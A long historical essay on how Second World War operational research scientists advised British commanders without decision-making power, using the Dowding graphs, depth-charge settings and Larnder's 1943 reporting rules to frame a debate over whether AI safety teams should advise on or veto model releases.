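# Scientific advice without executive authority: wartime operational research and the powers of AI safety teams

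## Operational research and the rule that analysts advise

Operational research is the scientific study of ongoing operations, meant to give those in charge a quantitative basis for their decisions. British scientists began it in the late 1930s while making radar useful to the Royal Air Force (RAF), and during the Second World War the British and American services placed groups of scientists inside the headquarters that ran the fighting. The scientists could study what they liked and recommend what they thought right, but commanders made the decisions and answered for the results. This division of labour is now in dispute at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Their safety teams, which assess a model's dangers and safeguards, can advise against releasing it, but it is not settled whether they should also be able to block the release. NASA, the American space agency, is an intermediate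 case because, after losing two space shuttles, it gave some of its engineers a formal authority that the wartime scientists did not have.

### Larnder's graphs, May 1940

In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, the French government asked Britain for ten more fighter squadrons. Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, who was responsible for Britain's air defence as head of Fighter Command, wanted to refuse. Harold Larnder, a radio engineer, led a small group of civilian scientists at Dowding's headquarters in Stanmore. Overnight, Larnder prepared graphs for Dowding to show ministers. The graphs compared current daily fighter losses with the rate of replacement and projected the difference forward, so that a reader with no mathematical training could see how soon the force would run down.

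The figures behind such a graph were grim. HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, a chapter of the British official history, counts fifty-seven fighter squadrons in the spring of 1940, six of them in France, and puts Dowding's minimum need at home at about fifty-two. Fifty-one were therefore at home, one too few, before the French asked for reinforcements, and sending ten more would have left forty-one. Vintage Aviation Echo, an aviation history site, gives 250 Hurricanes destroyed between 8 and 18 May, about 25 a day. A squadron normally put twelve aircraft into the air, so the ten squadrons France wanted equalled about five days' losses.

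The decision belonged to the War Cabinet under Winston Churchill. Dowding commanded the fighters at home but did not decide how many went abroad, so on this question he too was an adviser, one step above Larnder. In his official despatch, printed in The Gazette, Dowding recalled seeing "my resources slipping away like sand in an hour-glass" and asking to state his case to the War Cabinet in person.

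Operational researchers have long told the rest of the story as a triumph for their subject, in which Churchill was inclined to help an ally, Dowding produced the graphs, and the fighters stayed. How much the graphs mattered is disputed. Most accounts date Dowding's appearance to 15 May, although he remembered it as being in the latter part of the month, and on 16 May the War Cabinet agreed to send more fighters. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, instead credits a written note by Dowding, which Sir Cyril Newall, the Chief of the Air Staff, took to the Chiefs of Staff. They recommended sending no more squadrons, and Churchill agreed on 19 May. If the order of events is right, the graphs cannot have settled the matter alone, though they may have prepared ministers for the argument in the note. In both versions, neither the scientist nor the air marshal had the power to decide.

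### What an operational research section was

*The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the Air Ministry's official history, begins at Bawdsey Manor, a house on the Suffolk coast where the government developed radar. The early radar stations measured an aircraft's distance to within a mile or two, but errors in direction could put its position off by ten or twenty miles. Staff in a "filter room" had to combine conflicting reports from several stations into a single track and pass it on quickly enough for fighters to use. During the air exercises of 1938, a team under E. C. Williams studied how the staff plotted and passed on information and how skilled the observers were. RAF observers with six months' practice turned out to be better at operating the sets than the scientists. A. P. Rowe, a senior member of the Bawdsey staff, apparently gave this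 kind of work the name "operational research".

Williams's team was so useful to the filter room during the 1939 exercises that Dowding asked for a permanent section at Stanmore. Putting civilians into an operational headquarters was unusual, and the Air Ministry gave three reasons for it: almost nobody in the RAF yet understood radar, technical officers tended to care more about the equipment itself than about its effect on warfare, and scientists at the headquarters could tell their former colleagues at Bawdsey what to build next.

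The first filterers were non-commissioned wireless operators. In early 1940 the section's scientists, who stood watch beside them, saw that many filtered poorly and lacked the standing to deal with the stations and the plotters. The section recommended to Fighter Command's Chief Signals Officer that filterers hold commissions, and after some discussion the command agreed. Later that year, when mass raids were saturating the radar chain, the command asked for a report on the whole system. The scientists tested how much information operators, tellers and plotters could each handle, looked for the weakest link, and proposed, among other things, that each fighter group have its own filter room. The command adopted many of the proposals.

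At the time of Larnder's graphs, the section still formally belonged to the Bawdsey research station. Air Marshal Sir Sholto Douglas, Dowding's successor, insisted that it answer to him for its work, which left the Air Ministry with only nominal control. The sections in Coastal Command and Bomber Command followed that precedent. From the summer of 1941, a group of scientists attached to a military headquarters and answering to its commander was called an operational research section. By then, according to *The Origins of OR*, a guide by INFORMS, the American professional society for the field, "operational research" covered research on tactics and planning whether or not it involved new technology.

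Operational research was a large effort by the standards of wartime science, but tiny beside the forces it studied. Fighter Command's section had 63 scientific staff by 1943, and at the end of March 1945 the RAF had 200 scientific officers on operational research in its commands at home and overseas. The Admiralty and the British Army had their own groups. The US Navy started one in April 1942, and later that year Bomber Command's section trained its counterpart in the American Eighth Air Force. Few of the recruits were specialists in war. One recruit's list of the Coastal Command section, repeated on the popular history site HistoryNet, included "an expert on the sex life of the oyster." Fighter Command took on botanists, schoolmasters and an insurance executive.

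### The rule as contemporaries stated it

Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer who became scientific adviser to Coastal Command in March 1941, gave the fullest early account of what position such people should hold. On 16 September 1941 he explained the work to senior staff at the Admiralty, and the notes of that talk became "Scientists at the Operational Level". According to the Royal Society's catalogue entry, *Scientists at the Operational Level*, the notes led to his appointment as the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research that December. They also reached the RAF as it was formalising its own sections, and INFORMS's *Patrick M. S. Blackett* credits them with helping to define the subject.

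Blackett described an exchange in which the operational staff supply the scientists with data and an understanding of operations, and the scientists analyse the data and "are thus able to give useful advice." The work usually began with the records of an operation, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats. The scientist analysed them numerically, tried to explain the results by the known performance of the weapons, and only then considered what change in tactics might improve them. Blackett thought the first step valuable by itself, because operational staffs often did not know what they were actually achieving. He thought scientists should do the analysis mainly because so much of it involved probability and the theory of errors, in which serving officers generally had no training. The best officers were also in executive posts and had no time for detailed analysis.

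One of his examples shows the kind of advice officers received. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but in action A scores two successes and B four. To judge whether B is the better weapon, Blackett pointed to the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly x hits, when the average is m, as e^(−m) × m^x / x!. If crews used the two weapons equally often and the department was right about A, B would still score four or more of every six successes about 18 per cent of the time. The record from action is therefore weak evidence against the calculation, and a commander who dropped weapon A because of it might well be making a mistake. Blackett hoped that such thinking would keep the services from "running the war by gusts of emotion."

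He wanted the section to be an integral part of the command and to work with all its departments, with its head directly responsible to the commander-in-chief. The scheme gave the scientists no power to make decisions. He reproduced the note in a 1948 essay and wrote about the subject again in 1950, in the first issue of *Operational Research Quarterly*. By then operational research was becoming a civilian profession.

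American practice was much the same. The US Navy's Operations Research Group worked mainly by giving naval officers documents that suggested an action or supplied the technical background needed for a decision. It answered individual officers in memoranda and circulated longer research more widely as studies. Members also helped plan submarine hunts and barrier patrols at bases around the Atlantic, always on the staff of the local naval commander.

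The plainest statement of the rule came in 1963, when the Air Ministry wrote in a history that senior scientists could have a powerful influence on operations, yet "rarely, if ever, acted in any other than an advisory capacity", and left responsibility for decisions to the staff officer. Because this describes how people behaved, and draws largely on accounts the sections themselves supplied after the war, it is weaker evidence than an order or regulation would be. The same history also contains at least a partial exception. In the first months of the war, scientists helped run the filter room, and when reports of an aircraft's height conflicted, a scientist sometimes chose the figure. Fighters once found a German Dornier bomber off Lincolnshire at 18,000 feet, the height a scientific observer had settled on although at least one station had reported 5,000, and nobody had treated that figure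 as a recommendation. This arrangement ended when officers of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force took over the duty and the scientists went back to studying the room.

### Rank, access and a place at the table

The head of an operational research section in one of the RAF's home commands normally held a civil service grade equivalent to wing commander, which made him junior to the heads of the air staff branches he advised. To compensate, he was made Scientific Adviser to the commander-in-chief and could see the commander directly whenever he needed to. Most of the scientists did not think this was enough and wanted the same rank as their air staff counterparts. Overseas they wore uniform and held honorary commissions, partly because civilians near the front found it hard to move about and might be treated badly if captured.

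The analysts also disagreed about the merits of being civilians. Some held that it preserved their impartiality. The head of Fighter Command's section replied that senior officers would listen to anyone who knew his job, and that joining the service would at least solve the endless problems over pay, transport and compensation for injury. His counterpart in the Mediterranean favoured civilian status even in the battle zone. He argued that a uniform made it harder to talk to other ranks as equals, and that a research worker should wear one only when he had to.

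*Working with Montgomery*, a memoir Basil Schonland wrote in 1951 (Schonland, 2006), gives the most detailed account of the adviser's life. Schonland, a South African physicist who had served on the Western Front in the First World War, became scientific adviser at 21st Army Group in April 1944. This was the British and Canadian force that General Bernard Montgomery would soon lead into Normandy. Schonland was a brigadier and thought the rank exactly right, because a lower one would have made the work almost impossible and a major-general would have been on awkward terms with the four brigadiers on whom everything depended, those for intelligence, operations, plans and staff duties. He ate in the Brigadiers' Mess, and thought an adviser could not do the job properly until the other brigadiers called him by his first name.

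Schonland's own staff was a major, a clerk and a driver. He did not command the army group's operational research section, which came under the brigadier for staff duties, the officer in charge of training and equipment policy. When a visiting officer thought he should have taken the section over, Schonland replied that its studies of weapons and training were the brigadier's business, and that having it report to a second superior would have caused confusion. He steered the section indirectly, by suggesting subjects and persuading the brigadier to give the scientists a good deal of freedom. He directed it himself only on air matters, for which neither the army nor the air force had prepared well.

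Schonland hardly ever saw Montgomery. Advice went to the chief of staff, Major-General Francis de Guingand, who took full responsibility for what followed, and Schonland regarded himself as de Guingand's adviser. Some of the work was solving what he called conundrums, such as whether the Germans could electrify the sea off the landing beaches with cables from local power stations (an elementary calculation and a word with a physiologist showed that they could not), and how much of southern England V-2 rockets could still reach once the army stood on the Dutch frontier. But he considered it his chief function to see that somebody acted on the section's reports, and the section's lack of authority made this harder. Its scientists complained at the end of the campaign that many of their ideas had been lost in reports nobody read, and that they had needed a highly ranked adviser to get them tried.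 Schonland, who had left in November 1944, found this too gloomy and replied that commanders had adopted many of the ideas. Both sides assumed that even a good report needed someone to press for its adoption.

Physical distance could undo all this. An army group had a main headquarters for planning and a rear headquarters for supply, pay and the like. When the main headquarters moved to Portsmouth before the invasion, Schonland was left in London with the rear. He was convinced that an adviser in the wrong headquarters would know little of operations and be "quite valueless," so he appealed to de Guingand and got himself moved.

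Fighter Command came close to running the experiment in 1943, when it moved its operational research section from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, only a few miles away. The scientists kept their posts and their subject but lost daily contact with the operations and intelligence branches, and the Air Ministry recorded that the work "soon fell below standard." The headquarters of Air Defence of Great Britain later took the section back in. The history gives no measure of the decline, and the section also had other troubles. A mass of routine statistical work had enlarged it and diluted its talent, and experienced people kept leaving to start sections elsewhere. Sir Arthur Harris, who commanded Bomber Command, reached the same view without such a move. He held that scientists on short attachments could never be as satisfactory as those who shared the life of the command.

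### The reasons given at the time

Signals, track charts and combat reports were kept in the operations room, and secrecy generally prevented technical establishments elsewhere from having them. Blackett therefore concluded that scientists had to do the analysis in or near that room or not at all. Their presence there depended on trust. Schonland wrote that a commander in the field required absolute loyalty from his staff, and that the scientists were there to serve the commander "and no one else." If an adviser or a section had sent comments on operations back to the War Office without approval, Schonland wrote, the commander would have sent the scientists home.

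The argument for keeping the scientists civilian and outside the chain of command was that they could report their findings frankly and hear the truth from aircrew and mechanics. A few officers doubted that the scientists were impartial. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett, who led the Pathfinders, the crews who marked targets for the bombers, complained that the scientists tended to start from preconceived ideas and then set out to prove them.

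Another reason was that commanders knew things the scientists did not. Sir John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943 and thought operational research essential to any modern air force, said that calculation could supplement but never replace "the habit of strategic thought born of years of study." He added that a professional officer also knew how people react to fear, fatigue and discomfort. Larnder made the point more gently to his own staff in 1943, reminding them that officers had something to offer which the scientist lacked. According to McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's *Blackett's War*, Slessor wrote of one disputed recommendation that the scientists "must stick to their lasts" and that nobody could forecast a battle by doing sums. McCue thinks events mostly supported the scientists.

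Schonland gave one of his own mistakes as an example. Before the invasion he worked out how to clear a path through a minefield by dropping a string of small bombs from a low-flying aircraft, and he got a high-level conference called to consider it. The air commander objected heatedly that clearing each minefield would probably kill several airmen and destroy one or two aircraft. Schonland, whose calculation had left out the crews, admitted that the objection was right.

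The last reason was responsibility. Someone had to order men into action and answer for the losses, and contemporaries held that this could not be shared with people who merely calculated. When de Guingand accepted advice, the decision became his, and so did any failure. The scientists could recommend a change that later proved wrong without having ordered anyone to die for it, although nobody at the time seems to have said so this bluntly. All these reasons came from experience of a single arrangement, because the services had no sections with executive authority to compare with the advisory ones.

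### Advice, recorded dissent, sign-off and veto

Executive authority is the power to give orders or make the decision, with responsibility for the result. Someone without it may still have more than a right to speak. Power can be divided into four degrees, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What its holder may do | What the person in charge must do | Can the action go ahead over the holder's objection? |
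|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Study, speak and recommend | Nothing | Yes |
| Recorded dissent | Lodge a written objection | Answer it | Yes, once answered |
| Sign-off | Withhold a required approval | Obtain the approval, or go to a named superior | Only if that superior overrides |
| Veto | Stop the action | Comply | No |

The French request of May 1940 illustrates the differences. Larnder had the power to advise, and used it by giving Dowding the graphs. With a right of recorded dissent, he could have filed an objection that the War Cabinet had to answer before the squadrons left, though it could then have sent all ten. If the rules had required his sign-off, the squadrons would have waited until he approved or until some named person, presumably Churchill, overruled him and took the blame. With a veto, Larnder could have kept the squadrons in England whatever Churchill wanted, and would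 have had to answer for the consequences in both France and London.

The closest wartime practice came to recorded dissent was Dowding's written note, which put an objection to the Chiefs of Staff in terms they could hardly ignore. But Dowding was a commander-in-chief, and no rule obliged anyone to reply. Where the services did require an approval, it was the scientists who had to obtain it. At 21st Army Group, a report on operations could wait a long time for the commander or his chief of staff to clear it before the War Office saw it.

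## Coastal Command, 1941 to 1943: advice taken, advice not sought and rules for frank reports

The scientists at RAF Coastal Command had only the weakest of these powers, the right to advise. In 1941 and 1942 the command nevertheless changed the setting of its main anti-submarine weapon on their recommendation. But it chose a new bomb at a meeting that none of the scientists attended. By June 1943 the head of their section had written rules for what its members could put in a report, how bluntly they could write, and who could read it.

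Coastal Command's aircraft protected convoys and hunted German submarines, known as U-boats. In the spring of 1941 the Admiralty took operational control of the command, which remained part of the RAF. Its operational research section never had more than about twenty-five members. The historian Baxter, who worked through the command's correspondence, gives a figure of about one attack on a U-boat for every 500 hours of flying, and a crew on anti-submarine duty could expect to make only one attack in its whole tour. In 1941 nearly all of these attacks failed to sink the U-boat.

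### The depth of the explosion

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, containers of explosive that water pressure sets off at a chosen depth. The most important type weighed 250 pounds, and crews dropped several in a line, called a stick. A charge would almost certainly sink a U-boat within its lethal radius, which experiments put at only 15 to 20 feet. In the first two years of the war the charges usually exploded 100 to 150 feet down.

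That depth came from a reasonable calculation. A U-boat that saw an aircraft coming would dive, and according to McCue it had been out of sight for an average of fifty seconds when the aircraft arrived overhead. Planners worked out how deep it could go in that time. Because it would also have moved sideways in an unknown direction, they advised crews to spread the charges widely.

E. J. Williams, a Welsh physicist whom Blackett had recruited, went through the records of past attacks. Of 215 attacks up to May 1941, two had definitely sunk a U-boat. Another 2.5 per cent had probably sunk one, and 15 per cent had done some damage. Williams also found that in about 40 per cent of attacks the aircrew could still see the U-boat as they attacked, or had lost sight of it less than fifteen seconds before.

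A charge that explodes at 100 feet and kills within 20 feet cannot destroy anything less than 80 feet down, so U-boats that dived late were safe. Those that dived early might be at the right depth, but the aircraft's crew had to guess where they had gone. Williams estimated that a U-boat partly visible or just under water was about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for more than fifteen seconds. He recommended that crews stop planning attacks around the average U-boat, set the charges to 25 feet and drop them closer together.

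Others had noticed much of this before Williams. In December 1939 analysts who apparently belonged to an RAF armament group had pointed out that many U-boats were at or near the surface when attacked, and that attacks on deep ones would achieve little. The air staff at Coastal Command also knew that surfaced boats mattered most, but the depth setting was not changed. Williams had a count from the command's own attacks, and a forecast that the changes would raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 1 or 2 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent. He also worked in the headquarters that had to use the weapon. It is hard to tell now which of these advantages got his advice accepted.

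The Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Warfare Committee accepted his report at its first meeting, in the summer of 1941, and the change then came in steps. Lancaster University's *Choosing the Depth*, a summary of the section's work, dates a 50-foot setting to the end of 1941. Because of fuse errors, the real depth could be about 65 feet, still too deep to reach a surfaced boat. The 25-foot setting came into general use in the summer of 1942, about a year after the committee accepted the argument for it.

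Part of the delay was mechanical. According to the Air Ministry's history, no firing mechanism worked at 25 feet until July 1942. But according to the same history, no charge could explode at less than 100 feet in 1941, which is hard to reconcile with the 50-foot setting. Walton, an independent scholar who has studied the section's work, describes a long effort to persuade the air staff with evidence. Captain George Creasy, who directed anti-submarine warfare at the Admiralty, needed no persuading. In February 1942 he wrote that if the shallow setting and a stronger explosive had been available over the previous six months, a large proportion of the U-boats listed as seriously damaged would have been "in the bag".

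The section had also been pressing for the stronger explosive, Torpex. The chance that some part of a U-boat lies inside the lethal sphere grows as the cube of the radius, so a radius 20 per cent larger multiplies that chance by 1.2³, or about 1.73. Torpex was a mixture of TNT, aluminium powder and RDX, a powerful but scarce compound that Bomber Command wanted for its own bombs.

Air Chief Marshal Sir Philip Joubert, who took over Coastal Command in June 1941, asked for Torpex that December. Air Commodore Patrick Huskinson of the Ministry of Aircraft Production replied that the figures for its superiority were unreliable. Joubert sent this reply for comment to Blackett, who was just moving to the Admiralty. Blackett answered that Huskinson, perhaps unconsciously, wanted to play down Torpex so that nobody would take RDX from the RAF's "big and beautiful bombs". A serving officer could not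 easily have written that about an air commodore to his own commander-in-chief. Joubert renewed his demand, supported by Blackett's arguments, and the first Torpex charges reached his squadrons at the end of April 1942.

### How large the gain was

The change of depth setting became the standard success story of operational research, but accounts differ widely on how much it helped. In the American version, which HistoryNet repeats, scientists moved the setting from 75 feet to 25 and air attacks immediately became five times as effective.

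| Estimate | Attacks that sank a U-boat, before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams's forecast in 1941, from Baxter | 1 to 2 per cent | 10 to 20 per cent | About tenfold |
| American version, from HistoryNet | Not given | Not given | Fivefold |
| Second half of 1942, from Lancaster University, against the attacks Williams studied | 1 per cent, or 3.5 per cent with probable sinkings | 7 per cent | Sevenfold, or twofold |
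| 1941 to 1944, visible U-boats only, from Walton | 2 to 3 per cent | About 40 per cent | Thirteen- to twentyfold |

The largest figure covers three years in which almost everything about the attacks improved. The figures for late 1942 are closer to a test of the forecast, and by that test it was too high. They also depend heavily on the starting rate. If the probable sinkings of 1941 were real, the rate only doubled. Even the definite sinkings are a weak base, because two sinkings in 215 attacks is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 3 per cent.

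It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from the depth setting, so no reliable multiple can be attached to it. Blackett wrote after the war that captured U-boat crews thought the British had a new explosive, when "we had only turned a depth-setting adjuster". Baxter objects that the prisoners were right, since a new explosive, Torpex, had raised the underwater power of the charge by about half. Joubert thought the new setting had probably done at least as much as Torpex. The two changes reached the squadrons within about three months of each other, so their effects cannot be separated using the sinkings. With the section's encouragement, Coastal Command had also begun painting its aircraft white underneath, so that U-boats would see them later and more would still be near the surface when the charges fell. Even so, the geometry alone shows that the shallow setting was almost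 certainly right.

### The 600-pound bomb

Joubert had hoped that 20 per cent of attacks would sink a U-boat, and he blamed the weapon when fewer did. On 31 March 1942, a month before the first Torpex charges arrived, he asked the Air Ministry for a much larger weapon, a 500-pound charge filled with Torpex that crews could drop from as high as 5,000 feet. It became the 600-pound anti-submarine bomb.

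The command decided to go ahead with the bomb at a meeting where the operational research section had no representative. There is no sign that anyone kept the scientists out on purpose. The Air Ministry says that contact between the air staff and the scientists was sometimes spasmodic in the early days, and that people sometimes overlooked the need to have the section at staff meetings. It calls the decision "almost certainly a mistake" and adds that if the 250-pound charge had needed a replacement, a 100-pound bomb would have been better.

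Baxter traces the wording of that verdict to C. H. Waddington, a biologist who later led the section, so the official history was repeating the judgement of one party to the dispute. According to *Derek Law's Bibliography*, Waddington wrote his account of the section's work at the end of the war, but security restrictions kept it out of print until 1973.

By the end of 1942 the section was in open dispute with the air staff, which wanted a bigger explosion. The section preferred a larger number of small charges, so that more would go off within a given length of the stick, and it thought the urgent problem was aim. The air staff accepted aircrew reports that they usually dropped their charges within about 20 yards of the target along the line of flight and 10 yards to the side. If those reports were right, the charges were landing where they should but were too weak. If the crews were missing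 by much more, the 250-pound charge had never been properly tested, and a heavier bomb would miss too.

By a rough calculation, a heavier bomb could do little to make up for a bad miss. The section found that the force of an underwater explosion fell off nearly with the square of the distance. If the amount of explosive is proportional to total weight, a 600-pound bomb would reach √(600 ÷ 250), or about 1.55, times as far as a 250-pound charge, which would increase the lethal radius from 19 feet to 29 feet. The Admiralty had thought the force fell in inverse proportion to distance, which would give about 46 feet. Both figures are much smaller than an error of 60 yards (180 feet).

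Scientists settled the argument about aim with photographs. Some aircraft carried cameras fitted with mirrors to record the attack behind them, and from the pictures the scientists measured the position of the explosions against the U-boat and the horizon. The work was slow, and in the summer of 1943 crews photographed about two-thirds of their attacks, but only about a quarter of the attacks yielded pictures that could be measured with reasonable accuracy. The early results showed errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line of flight and about half that to the side. The sticks of depth charges were centred some 60 yards ahead of the conning tower, because crews were under an order to allow for the U-boat's forward movement and were allowing far too much. Walton reports 50 per cent more kills after the command withdrew that order.

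The Air Ministry records that the photographs also showed larger errors than the section itself had estimated. In 1941 Williams had wanted the charges closer together, but after putting the measured errors into its calculations, the section recommended increasing the spacing from 36 feet to 100. It predicted that the share of attacks that succeeded would rise from 19 per cent to 26. Coastal Command accepted the recommendation in March 1943 and issued the section's report as a tactical memorandum.

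A scientist at the meeting probably would not have stopped the bomb. In January 1942 Air Vice-Marshal G. B. A. Baker, the senior air staff officer at Coastal Command, wrote in a letter that the section put the average bombing error at 60 to 80 yards. (This is hard to reconcile with the official claim that the photographs showed larger errors than the section expected.) Headquarters therefore had its own scientists' figure two months before Joubert asked for a bigger weapon. Baxter suggests that blaming the aim would have reflected badly on Joubert's crews, and that Joubert may sincerely have believed their reports.

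The figure would still have been harder to overlook if a scientist had attended the meeting. Waddington disliked the saying that scientists should be "on tap, but not on top". Walton quotes him as wanting them to be members of a team, with as much respect as the practical value of their advice could earn. At this meeting, a member of the team could have told the officers choosing the bomb about the bombing error. A right of recorded dissent would have gone further, because the officers would have had to answer the objection before going ahead.

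### Two successes against four

In August 1942 Joubert wrote to Captain C. F. Clarke, Creasy's successor, that he was more and more disappointed with the Torpex charge. An RAF aircraft had mistakenly attacked a British submarine, HMS Talisman, apparently with some accuracy, but Joubert had heard that the submarine went on to the Mediterranean "quite undisturbed". Clarke replied that the charges had fallen across the stern while the submarine was 47 feet down, and that the damage needed at least fourteen days of repairs. Joubert had taken a single attack as evidence against the weapon, and had been misinformed about the attack's result.

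Blackett's example, in which weapon B scores four successes to weapon A's two although a technical department rates A 50 per cent better, was a warning against this sort of inference. Suppose that crews used the weapons equally often and that the department is right. For every success by B there should then be 1.5 by A, so the chance that any one success belongs to B is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 0.4. If the successes follow the Poisson distribution, each of the six is like a separate draw with that chance. The probability that B gets at least four is the sum of three terms:

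- exactly four: 15 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6² = 0.138
- exactly five: 6 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6 = 0.037
- all six: 0.4⁶ = 0.004

The 15 and the 6 are the numbers of ways to choose which of the six successes are B's. The total is 0.179, so a result at least this favourable to the worse weapon would turn up in about 18 per cent of such trials.

This does not show that A is better. If B is instead 50 per cent better, the chance of exactly four successes out of six for B is 0.311, 2.25 times the chance if the department is right. An officer who had thought the department three times as likely to be right as this rival theory should still lean towards A after the battle reports, but only by four to three. An officer who had thought the two equally likely should now lean towards B. The arithmetic gives the size of the shift, but each officer still has to judge how much to trust the department's calculation before taking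 the battle reports into account.

Somebody also has to check the assumption that crews used A and B equally often. If they had used B twice as often as A, then by the department's own figures B would have about 3.4 of the six successes, and a score of four would be no surprise. The conditions of use need checking too, because a weapon that crews dropped mostly on surfaced U-boats would look better than one they dropped on deep ones.

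With more evidence in the same proportion, such as a score of twelve to twenty-four, the chance of B doing so well if A were superior would fall to about one in a thousand. But at the rate in Williams's records, six sinkings took around 650 attacks, and thirty-six would have taken nearly 4,000. A commander could not wait for that many, and it was up to him to weigh the harm of keeping a poor weapon against the harm of dropping a good one.

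There was a case for having the 600-pound bomb in reserve. In a tactical instruction, Coastal Command told pilots that an attack with 250-pound charges was most unlikely to succeed if the U-boat had been under for more than 30 seconds when the charges exploded. The bigger bomb, which exploded at 35 feet and had a longer reach, had a good chance of success against a U-boat that had been under for up to 40 seconds. The command said its limit for releasing the bomb was temporary, until it had enough data to assess the weapon.

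The case for bombing from a safer height became stronger in the summer of 1943, because U-boats had begun to stay on the surface and fight with anti-aircraft guns. In July and August, when their fire was heaviest, they shot down about 11 per cent of the aircraft that attacked them. Critics wanted the command to switch to high attacks with the 600-pound weapon. Sir John Slessor, who had replaced Joubert in February, disagreed. The section's figures showed that the exchange of aircraft for U-boats greatly favoured the Allies, and the low attacks continued. Between July and October 30 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal. Joubert's request might now seem farsighted if the U-boats' guns had been more effective.

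The 600-pound bomb accounted for one U-boat in 1943. By the end of the war the command had used 97 of them in 28 attacks, against 5,790 Torpex depth charges in 1,170 attacks. Twenty-eight attacks are too few to judge the bomb by, but they show that the command had little use for it. Baxter cites the historian Christina Goulter's view that Joubert "came close to sinking his Command's anti-submarine effort" by preferring the bomb. That seems too strong, because the 250-pound charge stayed in service throughout, and in September 1942 the Admiralty's committee refused to give the new bomb any Torpex.

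### Larnder's paper of June 1943

Harold Larnder, who had drawn the graphs for Dowding in 1940, moved from Fighter Command to lead the Coastal Command section at the end of 1942. On 9 June 1943 he wrote a paper on how his scientists should prepare their reports and who should receive them. The Air Ministry prints it in full. The paper is mostly office procedure, but it specifies what the scientists could say, and to whom, more exactly than Blackett's note had.

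The section wrote reports at the command's request, but it could also write one because several small studies made a useful whole or because it "feels it should report on a subject." McCue thinks the best questions on both sides of the Atlantic were those the civilian analysts found for themselves, including the one about depth charges. The scientists gave much of their advice in notes, in minutes on files or in conversation rather than in reports.

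Larnder wanted every report to have a definite purpose. A report might aim to prompt action, in which case he wanted an estimate of the return, or to establish whether the command's measures were producing the expected results. A long report needed a summary explaining why and how the scientists had done the work, how reliable the findings were and what followed from them. Where the subject allowed, "positive recommendations should always be made", especially in the draft.

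Before sending a report to a senior officer, the scientists were normally required to get comments from every branch it concerned and attach them, so that the officer would read the criticism and the reply together. Larnder expected the comments to be short, because officers who had been properly consulted during the work should have little left to do except agree. The rule protected a branch from being criticised without its knowledge. It also gave the scientists a reason to settle their differences with the branch first, which could correct errors in a report or soften its criticism.

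Larnder told his staff that the wording of a draft "may be forceful" and that they could treat the subject almost without limit, provided that the report was honest, constructive and for the command's eyes only. He compared the section to a court jester, who could say things that would be lèse-majesté (an insult to the crown) from anyone else, and said the scientists should use this privilege occasionally but never abuse it. The comparison also fits for a reason Larnder did not spell out, which is that a jester can speak freely only while the king permits it, and the king need not take him seriously.

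No report could circulate, inside the command or outside it, without the permission of the commander-in-chief or, in his absence, the senior air staff officer. The scientists first sent a draft to the branch most concerned, suggested who should receive the report and asked for a draft covering letter. Once both sides agreed on the letter and the wording, the papers went up for approval, and only then could anyone make copies. The Operational Research Centre at the Air Ministry, which distributed reports to other sections and to the Americans, had no authority over the scientists at Coastal Command. It could pass on only what the commander-in-chief released, and only to the people he allowed.

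A report for outsiders normally needed a covering letter from the air staff. Larnder thought this sound, because the letter would give the findings more weight with scientists and officers elsewhere. If the staff did not support the findings in the letter, the section "must reckon it has failed", since it had not convinced its own command on an important point. The scientists therefore had to persuade the air staff, and a finding the staff continued to reject would seldom reach anyone else who could judge it. If these rules had been in force in 1942, the section could have told Joubert as forcefully as it liked that his crews were missing by 60 yards, but to report this to another command it would normally have needed the support of the staff who believed the crews.

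Larnder then gave the example of an investigation that finds the best way to use a piece of equipment, and also that "we have consistently used this equipment poorly". He thought other commands should hear about the best method, but saw no good in telling them about the poor use. The scientists should rewrite the report so that readers could not infer the failing from it.

The section had already produced findings of this kind. Theory and early trials had suggested that airborne radar would detect ships from farther away the higher the aircraft flew, and the air staff had based its policy on this. The scientists found from operations that flying above 2,000 feet gained little or nothing when searching for U-boats with the Mark II set. They argued about this until the autumn of 1942 with the headquarters signals branch and with the research establishment that had advanced the theory. A version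 rewritten under Larnder's rule could have recommended a lower height but would have had to leave out that Coastal Command had been sending its crews too high.

Under these terms, the commander got honest criticism without public embarrassment, and the scientists kept their access to his records and could write to him more bluntly than his officers could. Schonland's scientists in the army worked under much the same terms, and outside assessors of AI models now face a similar question when they negotiate publication terms with the companies. Larnder's reasoning was probably sound as far as it went, because a commander who expected his failings to be reported to another headquarters would have had good reason to show the scientists less.

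This harmed people outside the command. Another command with the same equipment would learn the right method but not that trained crews and a competent staff had been getting it wrong, so it had less reason to check for the same mistake in its own work. The establishments that designed the equipment lost evidence about how people misused it. The Air Ministry, which had to divide aircraft and equipment among the commands, received an account of each command's performance that the command had approved.

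Blackett had favoured more openness in his 1941 note, which recommended circulating reports on operations widely, including to the squadrons for aircrew to read, except where secrecy forbade it. He also thought the services had wasted considerable effort because operational staffs, scientists and technical establishments did not discuss their needs together. By secrecy he meant keeping information from the Germans. Larnder cared about that too, but his rule on rewriting also hid a command's mistakes from its own side.

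The paper records what Larnder told his staff to do, but there is no count of how many reports they rewrote or how many a commander held back. Some of what the rules kept out of written reports probably reached other headquarters through personal contacts, though only where somebody knew whom to ask. Canadian scientists worked in the section for a year or more at a time, and its members collaborated closely with the US Navy's anti-submarine analysts. In 1943 the scientific advisers of several commands also met a few times at the Royal Society, on what the Air Ministry calls a "demi-official" basis.

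## The Admiralty and convoy size, 1942 to 1943

By the autumn of 1942 U-boats were sinking merchant ships in the Atlantic at a crippling rate. Blackett, by then at the Admiralty, could not count on more aircraft to protect the convoys, so his group looked for a change the navy could make quickly with the ships it already had. They recommended larger convoys. Unlike the shallow-set depth charge, this needed no new equipment, but the Admiralty had to give up an old belief about convoy size. Blackett had to decide how sure he needed to be before recommending the change.

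### Forty ships, and never more than sixty

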